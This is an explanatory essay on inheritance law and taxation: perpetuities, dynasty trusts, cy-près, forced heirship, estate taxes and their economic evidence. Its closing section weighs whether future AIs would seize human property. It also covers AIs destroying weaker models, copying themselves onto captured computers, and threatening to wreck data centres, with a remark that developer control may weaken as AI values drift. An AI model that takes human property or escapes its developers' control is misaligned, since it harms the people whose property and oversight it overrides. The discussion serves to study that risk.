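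In practice the rule stops most family trusts from lasting indefinitely. Once every interest has vested, all the beneficiaries are known. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach explain that the beneficiaries can agree to end the trust when the period expires, whatever the founder wanted.

An owner can still extend the period to about a century. The people whose lives determine its length do not have to be her relatives, so English lawyers often named all the living descendants of a monarch. The Walt Disney Company did the same with the descendants of King Charles III in a 2023 Florida land agreement.

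### A century of compound interest

A long trust can control far more property than its founder ever owned. Suppose a trust begins with £10 million, earns 4% a year after inflation, and spends nothing. After a century it has:

£10 million × 1.04¹⁰⁰ ≈ £505 million

After two centuries the trust has about £25.5 billion. If the whole economy grows at 2% a year, the trust's share of it grows about sevenfold in the first century. Lam imagines the extreme case, a world of "Maximal Scrooges" who all order their wealth to accumulate for ever, until nothing is left for the living to control.

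The growth depends heavily on how much the trust spends. If the same trust paid out about half its return each year, it would have about £72 million after a century, and its share of the economy would stay roughly the same. Taxes, fees and bad investments also slow growth.

Peter Thellusson, a rich London merchant, died in 1797. He left his family some money but ordered trustees to invest about £600,000 and reinvest the income until every son, grandson and great-grandson alive at his death had died. The fortune would then go to the senior male descendants. His family challenged the will in *Thellusson v. Woodford*, but the courts upheld it, finally in the House of Lords in 1805, because it stayed within the rule against perpetuities.

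People feared that Thellusson's fund would grow to tens of millions of pounds. In 1800 Parliament passed an Act that generally stopped owners from making income accumulate for more than 21 years after their deaths, though it did not apply to Thellusson's will. The last of the relevant descendants died in 1856. At 4% a year, £600,000 would have grown to about £6 million by then, but after decades of lawsuits and poor management, the fund was not much larger than when it began.

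Wellington Burt's plan worked better. Burt, a Michigan lumber baron, died in 1919 and left his children and grandchildren mostly small allowances. He ordered that the bulk of his estate be held until 21 years after the death of the last surviving grandchild born in his lifetime. She died in 1989, and his descendants received $100 million or more in 2011, after agreeing among themselves how to divide it. Lam calls the will spiteful, but it was lawful because Burt set the delay at the maximum the rule allowed.

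### Why American states gave up the limit

A dynasty trust is designed to hold family wealth for many generations or forever. Only Idaho, South Dakota and Wisconsin had abolished the rule against perpetuities before 1986, when Congress changed federal tax law.

Before 1986, a rich family could avoid estate tax for several generations by giving each one only the income from a trust for life. When a daughter who received the income died, nothing passed from her to her own children, so there was nothing to tax. In 1986 Congress introduced a tax on such arrangements but exempted a fixed amount for each owner, originally $1 million. The exemption covered the money and all its later growth for as long as the trust lasted, and Congress left the time limit to state law. In a state without the rule against perpetuities, the trust could stay exempt for ever.

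Delaware abolished the rule against perpetuities for trusts of personal property in 1995. According to the official summary of its bill, the three states that had abolished the rule earlier had gained a competitive advantage in attracting trusts. Alaska followed in 1997, and by the end of 2004 twenty states allowed perpetual trusts. Banks and trust companies lobbied for these laws, and the legal scholar Joel Dobris wrote of this period, "When the bankers want something, they get it." These companies stood to gain business because a customer who wants to use another state's law usually appoints a trustee there.

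Sitkoff and Schanzenbach measured how much money the change attracted. They used the annual reports that banks and trust companies send to federal regulators, because private trusts do not appear in any public register. They compared the growth of trust assets in states that had abolished the rule with growth over the same years in states that had not, adjusting for economic conditions and other changes in the law.

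Up to 2003, abolishing the rule increased a state's reported trust assets by an average of about $6 billion, or 20%. The average account grew by about $200,000. Seventeen states abolished the rule in that period, which implies that roughly $100 billion moved to them, about a tenth of all reported trust assets. Trust assets increased only in states that did not tax the income of trusts from outside the state.

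The $100 billion is a rough estimate. The study covered only trustees who reported to federal regulators, and it did not show how many of the trusts would outlast the old rule's limit. But it compared the same states over time, so the result is hard to explain by rich states simply attracting trusts. The finding about income tax is also consistent with customers trying to reduce their taxes.

A second study, *Perpetuities or Taxes?* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff 2006), provides more direct evidence of their motives. It found that before the 1986 tax, a state that abolished the rule gained no extra trust business. The comparison rests on only three states. Still, if many rich people had badly wanted to control their property for ever, some of them should have set up trusts in South Dakota before there was a tax reason to.

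According to the earlier study, state governments collected little or no direct revenue from the new trusts, while local bankers and lawyers earned fees. These bankers and lawyers therefore did a great deal to extend the control of property by the dead.

### The law in 2026

Kraning's *Trust the Process* describes South Dakota as the centre of the American trust industry, with clients who include billionaires and foreign elites. Gislason's *500 Year Trusts in Minnesota* reports that Minnesota has replaced its 90-year period with a 500-year one for trusts created since 1 August 2025, and that more than 30 other states had already lengthened theirs. Faegre Drinker's *Updates to Minnesota Trust Law* likewise puts Minnesota among the majority of states that have made such a change. Texas has extended its general period to 300 years, according to Chambers' *Private Wealth 2026*.

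Some states have kept a rule against perpetuities. California still uses the uniform statute and applies it to interests created both before and after 1992 (Micheli, 2026, *Uniform Rule Against Perpetuities*). West Virginia also has a statutory rule (West Virginia Legislature, *West Virginia Code §36-1A*).

| Place | Usual limit for new private trusts |
|---|---|
| South Dakota | None |
| Florida, Utah and Wyoming | 1,000 years |
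| Minnesota | 500 years |
| Texas | 300 years |
| England and Wales | 125 years |
| Queensland | 125 years |
| California | The traditional period or 90 years |
| Ireland | None |

Outside the United States, the rule against perpetuities has been abandoned less completely than Lam suggests. In 1964 Parliament reformed the rule for England and Wales by introducing "wait and see", a change Lam misreports as a British repeal. An Act of 2009 then set a single period of 125 years for most new trusts. South Australia abolished the rule in 1996, not in 1984 as Lam writes. New South Wales changed its law in 1984, adopting an 80-year limit. Ireland did abolish the rule in 2009, as Lam says.

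### Charities that outlive their purpose

Charitable trusts can last for ever, even where family trusts cannot, so their instructions are more likely to become useless. If a charity's purpose becomes impossible or illegal, a court can apply the money to a similar purpose. Lawyers call this cy-près, from old French words meaning "as near as possible".

In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court had to decide what to do with money left by Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861. He had left $10,000 for books, newspapers and speeches that would turn the public against slavery, and $2,000 to help fugitive slaves. By the time the case was decided, the Thirteenth Amendment had abolished slavery. Jackson's relatives argued that the gifts had failed and the money should go to them. The court used the larger sum to educate freed slaves in the South and the smaller one to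 help poor black people in and around Boston, giving preference to those who had escaped from slavery.

Jackson would probably have approved of the court's use of cy-près. The court first asked whether he had a broader charitable aim behind his exact instructions, then looked for the nearest way to serve it. Under a strict reading of his will, the money would have gone to his relatives, so cy-près gave more weight to his wishes.

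Courts are much less willing to change a purpose that is merely inconvenient. Lam describes the case of Paul Smith's College in New York, which was short of money. The philanthropist Joan Weill offered it $20 million if it added her name to its own, but the will that had endowed the college required it to keep its original name for ever. In 2015 a judge refused to lift the restriction, even though the money could have helped students and staff and the new name would still have included the founder's family name.

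Lam objects more broadly that courts do not ask whether the money is badly needed elsewhere. If a university has a large fund for parapsychology and a small one for research into antibiotic resistance, a court will not move money from one to the other just because that would save more lives. English courts have a little more freedom than Lam describes. They may change a purpose that is no longer a suitable and effective use of the property, and they consider social conditions as well as the spirit of the gift. Defenders of the stricter approach could use Kelly's argument that donors will give less if they expect judges to redirect their gifts. That worry is fair for a gift made last year but less convincing when the donor died in 1850, since few people today would give less because a court had updated a purpose that old.

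### Promises that nobody has had to keep

The traditional rule roughly follows the limits of what an owner can know and care about. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach quote Arthur Hobhouse, an English lawyer, who said in 1871 that a settlor can judge well for the people he sees and knows, but that "natural affection does not extend" to those he cannot see and know. The people who carry out a will soon after a death may also have known the testator, as Joan knew Margaret, which makes it easier for them to care about her wishes, out of friendship or respect for her interests.

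Personal acquaintance cannot be the whole explanation, because Burt's trustees were still following his instructions when hardly anyone could remember him. Self-interest helps explain cases like his. Lam notes that England's newer landowners disliked entails when they wanted to buy land, but found them attractive once they had land to pass on. A limit of about a century suits people in this position because it lets them protect their children and grandchildren while escaping the instructions of anyone who died much earlier.

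Perpetual trusts are an apparent exception, since they give the dead far more time than the living need for their own families, but they are still untested. No trust created under Delaware's 1995 law has yet lasted longer than the old rule would have allowed, and none is likely to before about 2090. The legislators who promised to enforce these trusts brought business to their states at once, and they will be dead by the time the promise has to be kept beyond the old limit. Later legislatures may not keep it, just as the law protected chantry endowments when they were made but Parliament later abolished them.

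Even the founders of dynasty trusts may not care much about the distant future. Sitkoff and Schanzenbach point out that abolishing the rule typically first affects the founder's great-great-grandchildren, who share about 6% of the founder's genes. The founder will almost certainly never meet them.

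## Estate taxes and reserved shares for the family

The rule against perpetuities restrains an owner like Wellington Burt only long after his death, but many countries also limit what owners can do with their property at death. Forced heirship requires part of an estate to go to certain family members, and inheritance taxes take part of it for the public. Both restrict the owner's choice of who gets the property, which is the part of testamentary freedom that the arguments for wills support best.

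### Shares that a will cannot take away

The French Civil Code reserves part of a parent's estate for her children in equal shares. She may leave half as she likes if she has one child, a third if she has two, and a quarter if she has three or more.

If French law had governed Margaret's £270,000, Tom and Colin would each have had a right to £90,000, leaving £90,000 for her to give freely. Her will left £140,000 to Rosie and the hospice, which is £50,000 more than French law would have allowed. She could have given the hospice its £10,000 and Rosie £80,000. If she had wanted to favour Tom, she could have left him at most £180,000.

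Margaret could not have escaped the rule by giving her money away early. Suppose she had given Rosie £60,000 ten years before she died, and still left £270,000. French law adds the gift back, for a total of £330,000. Each son's share rises to £110,000, and so does the part she can give freely. Rosie has already had £60,000 of that part, so Margaret can leave only £50,000 of it by will. In France a parent's large gifts are provisional until she dies, whereas the argument that a bequest is just a late gift depends on owners being free to give while they live.

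A child has a right to the reserved share but may decline to claim it. Colin could ignore the will's defects and claim nothing, or sign away his claim in advance in the presence of two notaries. But his mother could not take away his share merely because they had stopped speaking.

### A daughter cut out of a will

England has no reserved shares. Under a 1975 Act, close relatives and dependants can instead ask a court for "reasonable financial provision" from an estate. A surviving spouse may get a generous share, but anyone else can get only what is reasonable for their maintenance.

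In the leading case, Melita Jackson, who died in 2004, left most of her £486,000 estate to charities. Her only child, Heather Ilott, had left home at 17 to live with the man she later married, and mother and daughter were estranged for most of the next 26 years. Mrs Ilott had five children and a family income of about £20,000 a year, including state benefits. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary of the judgment, *Ilott (Respondent) v The Blue Cross and others (Appellants)* (2017), Mrs Ilott had known for years that she would inherit nothing.

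A district judge awarded her £50,000. The Court of Appeal raised this to £143,000 so that she could buy her home, with an option to take another £20,000. The Supreme Court restored the original award. It treated the rule limiting awards to maintenance as a deliberate choice by Parliament that showed how much weight English law gives to testamentary freedom. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that the charities, like her, had not expected the money, but the justices answered that the people and charities a testator chooses do not have to justify their gifts by need or expectation.

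Under the French rule, an only child would have received at least £243,000 from the same estate, whatever her income. Colin would do worse in England than Mrs Ilott did. He can support himself, so he would probably get nothing.

Lady Hale, one of the justices, agreed with the result but called the state of the law unsatisfactory. Judges have no guidance on how to weigh the factors that make an adult child deserving or undeserving, and both judges and the public disagree about this. McDonnell, in *Blurring the focus*, thinks it vital to keep the Act flexible. But flexibility can make cases take longer to resolve. A French lawyer could have worked out the answer in an afternoon, whereas the Supreme Court ruled ten years after the first award.

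### Duty and knowledge

The usual defence of both systems is Locke's argument for inheritance, that parents have a duty to support their children. That duty covers a child of six, but not the people who usually inherit, because someone who dies at 85 tends to leave children in their fifties. It does not explain why a rich surgeon should have an enforceable claim on his mother's house. A defender of the French system can reasonably argue instead that the reserved share marks each child as an equal member of the family and protects all of them from a parent's spite or from a newcomer who wins the parent over late in life.

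Critics of forced heirship argue, like the Law Commission, that owners know their own families best. If Tom were the surgeon and Colin were severely disabled, a good mother might want to leave Colin everything, but the French rule would let her leave him only two-thirds. An English judge can take Colin's disability into account, but only after his mother, who knew the family best, has died.

An owner's knowledge of the family helps only if she uses it for the family's good. Mrs Jackson knew that her daughter was poor. Her decision may have been within her rights, but it is hard to defend as a well-informed judgement about who needed the money. If the purpose is support, the English approach fits better because it takes need into account. The French approach is cheaper to run and gives a parent less opportunity to use her will as a threat.

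### Taxing the estate or the heir

An estate tax applies to everything a dead person leaves, and an inheritance tax applies to what each heir receives. Britain's "inheritance tax" is really an estate tax. It takes 40% of the value above £325,000, with a further allowance for many family homes and exemptions for spouses and charities.

The difference matters when an owner decides how many heirs to name. The table compares the tax on a £600,000 estate under Britain's basic rule, ignoring the allowance for homes, with a hypothetical inheritance tax of 40% on anything each heir receives above £100,000.

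| | One heir | Six equal heirs |
|---|---|---|
| Estate tax | £110,000 | £110,000 |
| Inheritance tax | £200,000 | £0 |

An inheritance tax, which is charged on what each heir receives, gives an owner a reason to divide her property among more people. Mill's proposal to cap what any one person could receive would have a similar effect. There is little evidence on how much owners respond to the tax. An estate tax is easier to collect because the tax office deals with one estate instead of with each heir.

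### The law at the end of 2026

The United States taxes very few estates. The IRS's *Frequently asked questions on estate taxes*, a page from the federal tax authority, gives the exemption as $15 million for 2026, set by a law of July 2025. It rises with inflation to $15.48 million for people who die in 2027, according to Newsroom America's *IRS Releases 2027 Tax Inflation Adjustments, Standard Deduction Rises to $33,200* (2026). The top rate is 40%, as The Tax Adviser explains. If an unmarried woman dies in 2026 with $20 million, after debts and gifts to charity, her estate owes:

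($20 million − $15 million) × 40% = $2 million

That is a tenth of what she left. If she dies in January 2027, the bill falls to $1,808,000.

About three million people die in the United States each year, but executors filed only 7,195 federal estate tax returns in 2024, and some of those estates owed no tax. The IRS's *Estate Tax Returns Filed for Wealthy Decedents, Filing Years 2015–2024* (2026) reports a total tax of just over $23.3 billion on the 2024 returns. The total was nearly twice as high in 2023 because of a few very large estates.

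Britain taxes more people and has been extending the tax to more assets. About 5% of deaths led to inheritance tax in 2022–23, according to the IFS, a British research institute. Until April 2026, farmland and many family businesses could pass free of tax whatever they were worth. Full relief now covers only the first £2.5 million, and half of any value above that is taxable. The heirs to a £4.5 million farm would pay tax on £1 million of it, at most £400,000, in ten interest-free yearly instalments. The UK government's *What are the changes to agricultural property relief?* (2025) estimates that up to 185 estates claiming the farm relief will pay more in the first year. FarmingUK's *Farm inheritance tax stays as budget offers relief on fuel* (2026) reports that the October 2026 Budget left the change in place. Financial News' *Inheritance Tax on Pensions* (2026) reports that from April 2027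 the tax will also cover unspent pension savings, which owners could previously pass on largely untaxed.

Switzerland's cantons, its regional governments, run their own inheritance taxes. On 30 November 2025 the Swiss voted on a federal tax of 50% on estates and gifts above 50 million francs, about $62 million, to pay for climate policy. Bloomberg's *Swiss Reject Millionaire Inheritance Tax Fearing Exodus of Rich* (2025) reports that 78.3% voted against it, on a turnout of 43%, and that it failed in every canton. In 2015, 71% had voted against a 20% tax on estates above 2 million francs, according to Baker McKenzie (2025).

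The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compared its members' laws in 2021. Of the 36 countries it covered, 24 taxed property passing at death, and 20 of those taxed the heir. Ten had abolished such taxes, usually because the taxes were unpopular, easy to avoid or expensive to run for the money they raised. Sweden, which repealed its tax in 2004, had charged children on anything above about $8,000. The countries that kept a tax raised an average of 0.5% of their revenue from it.

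The proportion of estates that paid tax ranged from 0.2% in the United States to 48% in Brussels. In South Korea, only 2.2% of estates owed tax in 2018, but they held 39% of all the wealth passed on that year. Most countries tax spouses and children less than friends or distant relatives, so their tax laws favour the same people as forced heirship does.

### Three arguments about fairness

Governments most often defend these taxes by appealing to equal opportunity:

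1. People should start adult life with roughly similar chances.
2. Large inheritances give some people much better chances, through no effort of their own.
3. Taxing large inheritances, and spending the money on everyone, narrows the gap.
4. Governments therefore have a reason to tax them.

The second premise is clearly true at the extremes. Across 16 countries, the average inheritance ranged from about $30,000 to $526,000 among the richest fifth of households and from about $300 to $11,000 among the poorest fifth, according to the OECD's *Summary and recommendations*. But most heirs are well into adulthood when they inherit. Parents also give their children advantages that an estate tax can't reach, such as good schools and useful connections.

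Small inheritances can make wealth less unequal for a while, because £10,000 makes more difference to someone with nothing than £100,000 does to a millionaire. Arash Nekoei and David Seim (2023) followed Swedish heirs through official records and found that this effect reversed within about a decade, as poorer heirs spent the money and the richest kept theirs. Equal opportunity is therefore a reason to tax large inheritances and leave small ones alone. It is also a reason to tax each heir on everything she receives over her lifetime, as Ireland does, because an estate tax takes no account of how many people share the estate.

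The philosopher Jeremy Bentham offered a different argument in *Supply Without Burthen* (1795). He posed a riddle about a source of public money that would be a heavy tax if the state took a twentieth of it, but that nobody would feel if the state took the whole. His answer was the property of people who die without close relatives. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Taking property from people hurts them mainly by disappointing their expectations.
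2. If the law has never let distant relatives inherit, they do not expect to.
3. The state can therefore take such property without hurting them.

A nephew who thinks he owns an estate and then has to give up a twentieth of it feels robbed, but he would not feel the loss if he had never had a claim. Bentham would have kept the claims of close relatives and let owners who had no such relatives leave half their property by will.

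Bentham's argument overlooks part of what the owner loses. A childless woman who cannot leave her house to a friend is disappointed while she is alive, even if the friend never learns of her wish. Bentham's concession of half suggests that he saw this. His reasoning also supports more than he proposed, because children adjust their expectations too. If a country has taken 40% of large estates for half a century, an heir who plans sensibly counts on only the other 60%. This view makes sudden changes harder to defend, so it gives some support to British farmers who had spent decades planning around full relief.

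Opponents of these taxes usually complain of double taxation:

1. The owner already paid tax on the money when she earned it.
2. It is unfair to tax the same money twice.
3. Taxing it again at her death is therefore unfair.

The first premise is often false. If an American buys shares for $1 million and dies when they are worth $10 million, the law treats her heirs as if they had bought the shares for $10 million. Nobody pays income tax on the $9 million gain. British law also exempts such gains from capital gains tax at death. The second premise is also weak, because governments routinely tax wages and then tax what people buy with them.

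Anyone who thinks that tax should not depend on what people do with their earnings has a real objection to estate tax. Suppose two sisters earn the same salary and pay the same income tax. One spends everything on travel, while the other lives modestly and leaves £500,000 more than the tax-free threshold. The frugal sister's estate pays £200,000 in tax, and the traveller's pays nothing. Taxing heirs instead of the estate weakens the objection, because the heirs have not paid tax on that money before, but the frugal sister still has less to give.

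### Why two models of the best tax disagree

Economists have tried to settle the matter by asking which estate tax would do the most good overall, given that people respond to it. Emmanuel Farhi and Iván Werning's *Progressive Estate Taxation* (2010) found that the best policy subsidises every bequest, at a lower rate for larger ones.

A bequest benefits both the parent, who likes helping her child, and the child, who gets the money. The parent values the child's gain only as much as she cares about the child. A government that also cares about the child for the child's own sake will think she gives too little, and will want to subsidise bequests. The subsidy should be larger for children who would otherwise have less, because an extra pound does more for them. These subsidies amount to a progressive estate tax in which every rate is negative.

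Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Theory of Optimal Inheritance Taxation* (2013). Part of their reasoning follows from a simple sum. Suppose a tax at rate τ shrinks bequests from B to B × (1 − τ)ᵉ, where e measures how strongly people respond. The government collects:

τ × B × (1 − τ)ᵉ

Revenue is largest when the tax rate τ is 1 / (1 + e). If e is 0.2, a fairly weak response to the tax, that rate is 83%. Someone who will inherit nothing and doesn't want to leave anything would choose it, because the revenue could reduce the tax on her wages. Most people who inherit nothing hope to leave something, so they would prefer a lower rate. Using data from France and the United States, Piketty and Saez found that the best rate might be 50% to 60%, and higher for the largest fortunes.

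The two models differ partly in where unequal inheritances come from. In Farhi and Werning's model, rich parents are rich because they earn more, so an income tax can already address the inequality. In Piketty and Saez's, which seems closer to real life, two people with the same salary may inherit very different amounts. An income tax treats them the same, so only an inheritance tax can address the difference.

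They also differ in whose welfare counts most. Farhi and Werning give weight to every child who receives a bequest, while Piketty and Saez get their high tax rates by giving most weight to people who inherit little. Piketty and Saez's formula can produce a subsidy if the weights are reversed, so the result depends on a value judgment that mathematics can't settle.

### Less saving or better accountants

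Wojciech Kopczuk and Joel Slemrod studied the size of e, the response to the tax, in *The Impact of the Estate Tax on the Wealth Accumulation and Avoidance Behavior of Donors* (2001), using American estate tax returns from 1916 to 1996. Top rates varied greatly in that period, and when they were higher, the richest Americans reported smaller estates relative to the country's wealth. The estimates implied an e of about 0.16, so a 50% tax would reduce reported estates by roughly a tenth. The tax rate when people were 45, or the rate ten years before they died, predicted the size of their estates better than the rate in the year they died.

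That timing suggests that people plan ahead, perhaps by saving less or by hiding more, but researchers cannot tell which from tax returns alone. Wars and depressions also changed tax rates and fortunes at the same time. Kopczuk and Slemrod adjusted for economic conditions, but a single country's history gives only a few independent tests.

It matters a great deal which response accounts for the tenth. Suppose the American with $20 million moves her shares into a family partnership and gives her children stakes that they cannot easily sell. An appraiser may value these stakes at 30% less than the shares inside them. Her taxable wealth drops to $14 million and her tax bill from $2 million to nothing, although the family owns what it owned before and no investment is lost. If she had instead saved $6 million less, the economy would have lost the investment, and her heirs would have lost the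 money. Dynasty trusts also move wealth out of the tax's reach without reducing it.

Kopczuk's *Bequest and Tax Planning* (2007) found direct evidence of estate tax avoidance by comparing wealthy Americans who died suddenly with those who died after a long illness. The estates reported for those who had been ill for months or years were 15% to 20% smaller. Medical bills and lost income could not account for the gap, so he concluded that they had arranged their affairs on their deathbeds to reduce the tax. They seem to have cared about the tax all along but preferred to keep control of their money until they knew they were dying.

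European records also point to modest responses. Ulrich Glogowsky (2021) found that German gifts and inheritances clustered around the amounts at which tax rates go up. This shows that families were paying attention to the tax, but the overall response it implies is small. The method is good at detecting people who adjust the size of a transfer, but it would miss a businessman who had decided thirty years earlier to work less because of the tax.

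People can also avoid the tax by moving away. Marius Brülhart and Raphaël Parchet (2014) studied Swiss cantons, most of which cut or abolished their inheritance taxes in the late twentieth century because politicians feared losing rich pensioners to their neighbours. They found little sign in 36 years of data that wealthy old people had moved in response to the tax. American billionaires seem more mobile. Enrico Moretti and Daniel Wilson (2023) found that many left states with their own estate taxes after a change in federal law made those taxes more costly, though most states would still gain revenue by having an estate tax.

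The evidence gives little support to the fear that these taxes greatly reduce saving. The OECD reaches a similar view, though it notes that there are few studies. None of those studies examines a tax close to 100%.

### Heirs who stop working

The industrialist Andrew Carnegie thought that a parent who left his son great wealth deadened the son's talents and energies. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, David Joulfaian and Harvey Rosen tested this in *The Carnegie Conjecture* (1993). They matched American estate tax returns from the early 1980s with the heirs' income tax returns to see who had stopped earning by 1985. Among single people, 4.6% of those who inherited less than $25,000 had stopped, compared with 18.2% of those who inherited more than $150,000 (roughly half a million dollars today).

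People who inherit a lot may differ from those who inherit little, for example by being closer to retirement, but the gap remained after the economists allowed for age and earlier earnings. The comparison would also miss any heirs who cut back on work years before the money came. Jeffrey Brown, Courtney Coile and Scott Weisbenner (2010) dealt with part of that problem by asking older Americans in advance what they expected to inherit. Unexpected inheritances had a larger effect on retirement than expected ones.

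Heirs who work less after an inheritance are not necessarily making a mistake. A woman of 58 who leaves a tedious job because her father left her £200,000 may be using the money just as he hoped. Holtz-Eakin and his colleagues also found that inheritances helped self-employed people keep their businesses going. Governments that tax inheritances benefit from the effect, because taxed heirs work more and pay more income tax, but the gain is small. Fabian Kindermann, Lukas Mayr and Dominik Sachs (2020) estimated it at less than ten cents for each euro of inheritance tax in Germany.

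### Voters who will never pay

Many voters oppose these taxes, even though so few estates owe them that most people would support them out of self-interest. One explanation is that voters overestimate how many families pay. In a 2003 survey by the broadcaster NPR, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard's Kennedy School, about half of Americans thought that most families had to pay the federal estate tax. At the time, fewer than 2% of deaths led to any tax.

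In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Ilyana Kuziemko, Michael Norton, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva used online experiments with several thousand Americans to test how information affects support for taxes. Telling people about inequality barely changed their views on most taxes, but telling them how few estates pay the estate tax doubled support for it. This is strong evidence that not knowing this fact lowers support, because the researchers chose at random who received the information. However, the survey did not expose people to opposing advertisements, as a political campaign would.

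Misunderstanding explains the Swiss vote less easily. The threshold of 50 million francs was the most prominent fact about the proposal, so hardly any voters could have thought that it applied to them. It would have affected about 2,500 people, according to Wealth Professional's *In a haven for the ultra‑rich, voters reject a 50% inheritance tax*. But rich entrepreneurs had threatened to leave, and voters could reasonably fear that the country would lose the other taxes those entrepreneurs paid. The proposal also made no exemption for spouses or family firms and tied the money to climate spending that some voters did not want, so the result reveals little about voters' views on any one of these issues.

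In Britain, thousands of farmers protested in London against a plan to limit full inheritance tax relief on farms to £1 million. The government expected the plan to raise the tax bills of only a few hundred estates a year. Many protesters would never have paid more, but a farmer who doesn't know what his land will be worth when he dies may not be reassured by an official forecast. The government raised the limit to £2.5 million in December 2025.

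Views about fairness seem to matter at least as much as self-interest. In *Understanding Tax Policy* (2021), Stantcheva asked Americans about the estate tax and found that their opinions depended more on whether they thought it was fair than on how they thought it affected the economy. Someone with nothing to leave may believe that parents should be able to provide for their children, and apply that belief to a billionaire as readily as to Margaret. Such voters protect heirs who have done nothing to win their support, but many of them change their minds when they learn whose property the tax would take.

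## Whether AIs would have reason to respect human property

Suppose Rosie is 50 in 2070 and has put her grandmother's money into farmland and shares. AIs do every job better and more cheaply than she could, so nobody would pay her to work. She is a rentier, living on the rent and dividends from her property. The AIs could take everything she owns, and no human could stop them.

At six she was just as helpless, but many of the people who could have robbed her needed the same courts to protect their own property. It is less obvious that AIs would need those courts.

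The economist Robin Hanson suggested in 2009 that people in Rosie's position could do well. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, treats his argument as a version of a common hope about advanced AI. Hanson compared the problem to choosing a country to retire in. A retired woman wants low prices and neighbours who won't rob her. She cares much less whether they share her values, and since she no longer works, she doesn't need them to value her skills. Hanson thought humans should worry more about whether very capable machines keep the law than about what else the machines want. If the machines settled disputes with humans under the same law they used among themselves, humans could live comfortably on a small share of a very rich economy.

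A British pensioner's property is safe when she moves to Portugal partly because Portuguese owners want reliable courts for themselves, and partly because most Portuguese people would be ashamed to rob her. AIs that owned property might want reliable courts too. Whether they would feel anything like shame depends on how people build them. Hanson's comparison therefore holds only if what keeps law stable today would also restrain agents without human feelings.

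Some AIs probably would have reason to respect human property. Anyone who wants to strip a minority of its property has to recruit a majority before somebody reports him, and the people he approaches risk punishment if they keep quiet. They also have to wonder whether the new majority will turn on some of them next. But compassion and the habit of following rules that everyone else follows also help keep law stable. It is hard to tell how much that stability depends on these human traits, because nobody has seen a society without them. Sociopaths mostly obey the law, but they live among people who would punish them if they didn't.

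### The fear of being next

*The case for AI property rights*, an essay Assadi last edited in January 2026, makes the argument that depends least on human feeling. Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be free to refuse work, earn wages, make contracts and own land or shares. He would let humans own anything except AIs. He does not assume that AIs would want to hire humans or buy anything humans make.

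His argument runs as follows:

1. AIs own property, and rely on a legal system that protects it.
2. Each model expects newer models to make it obsolete one day, when it will have savings but no useful work.
3. If AIs seize human property because humans are useless, they set a rule that useless owners can be robbed.
4. That rule will later threaten the savings of every model that helped to set it.
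5. Each model therefore has a reason to leave human property alone.

Premise 2 comes from an interview on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, in which the host, Daniel Filan, pressed Assadi on why a working AI would identify with an idle human. Assadi imagined three grades of AI. The weakest still do useful work when the others propose to rob the humans. But they can see that they would be the weakest owners left after the robbery, and that one day they will be as idle as the humans are now.

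Neither man put numbers on this fear, but a simple sum shows how strong it has to be. Suppose a model owns property worth 100, its share of the seized human property would be worth 1, and it has a 50% chance of becoming obsolete. Suppose also that joining the seizure raises the risk that it will lose everything once it is obsolete. If that risk rises by 2 percentage points, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.02 × 100 = 1, which cancels the gain. Seizure fails to pay only if the risk rises by more than 2 points. If h is the human property as a fraction of the model's own, q the chance of obsolescence and r the rise in risk, seizure fails to pay when:

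q × r > h

| Human property, as a share of the model's own | Chance of obsolescence | Rise in risk needed to deter seizure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | More than 0.2 points |
| 1% | 50% | More than 2 points |
| 1% | 5% | More than 20 points |
| 1% | 1% | No rise is large enough |
| 10% | 50% | More than 20 points |

On these figures, humans are safer when they are relatively poor, because there is less to gain by robbing them. They are in the most danger from a model that expects to stay useful forever. The calculation leaves out losses from fighting and any later fall in investment, both of which would make seizure less attractive. It also assumes that a model gets some protection for itself by sparing humans. As in a bargain between generations, a model gains nothing by sparing humans if newer models will rob it anyway.

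One objection to Premise 1 is that a company has little reason to spend billions training an AI that keeps its wages. On AXRP, Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to hand over most of their pay, or be legally entitled to a share of each AI's earnings. Filan replied that a company able to make an AI give its money away could presumably also make it respect human property. Assadi answered that such control may work on early models but weaken over many generations as their values drift, and that property rights would still protect people after it failed.

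### Models that never retire

Property rights are useful because they help people plan and give them a reason to work. Filan argued that AIs could keep these benefits while protecting only the property of those who work. Assadi answered that working models would not want that rule, because each would eventually be excluded by it.

That is a good reply to a rule against idle owners, but AIs could instead adopt a rule against human owners, which would not apply to obsolete AIs. Royal wardship and the seizure of the chantries both had clear boundaries, so owners outside them could feel safe.

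Assadi considers a coalition of AIs against humans, but thinks it no more natural than various coalitions that mix the two, especially if AIs have worked inside human companies for decades. He adds that denying AIs rights would itself divide them from humans by giving them a common grievance. His view is plausible while humans and AIs are in business together, but less so once humans do nothing, because the owners who produce nothing would then be almost the same group as the human owners.

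Some AIs might also have no reason to fear obsolescence. On AXRP, Filan imagined that the best possible AIs, which would never be out of date, do 60% of the work, weaker AIs do 40% and humans do none. Assadi replied that if the best AIs robbed the humans, the weaker AIs would expect to be next and might strike, or at least demand higher pay. Filan then asked why the best AIs wouldn't destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which human conquerors can't do with land. Assadi thought the weaker AIs could threaten to wreck their own data centres. He also expected any economy to need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs, so the victors would have to build replacements.

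Filan doubted that valuable computers would stay easy to wreck, and Assadi agreed that this was an open question. His point about small models seems stronger, but it shows only that some weaker AIs would always exist. The best AIs could build new ones that had never seen the seizure, or that did not care about owning anything.

Upgrades could also remove the fear, because an old model that engineers can keep improving need never retire. Assadi asked why people couldn't be upgraded as well, and Filan said that engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify, whereas brains did not evolve to be. Assadi also suggested that models might go out of date even after technology stopped improving, because tastes change. For example, a model that is excellent at making one year's fashionable toy may be useless the next year.

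### Pigs, ants and ice cream

Humans take what they like from animals, and Filan wondered whether far more capable AIs would treat humans the same way. Assadi answers with an argument from the researcher Katja Grace, that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't talk to them. Ants would be very good at cleaning the insides of pipes if anyone could explain the job and agree on payment with them. AIs can already talk to people. Assadi also points out that Amazon does not take the stall of a man selling ice cream on a beach, even though he may understand almost nothing about how Amazon works.

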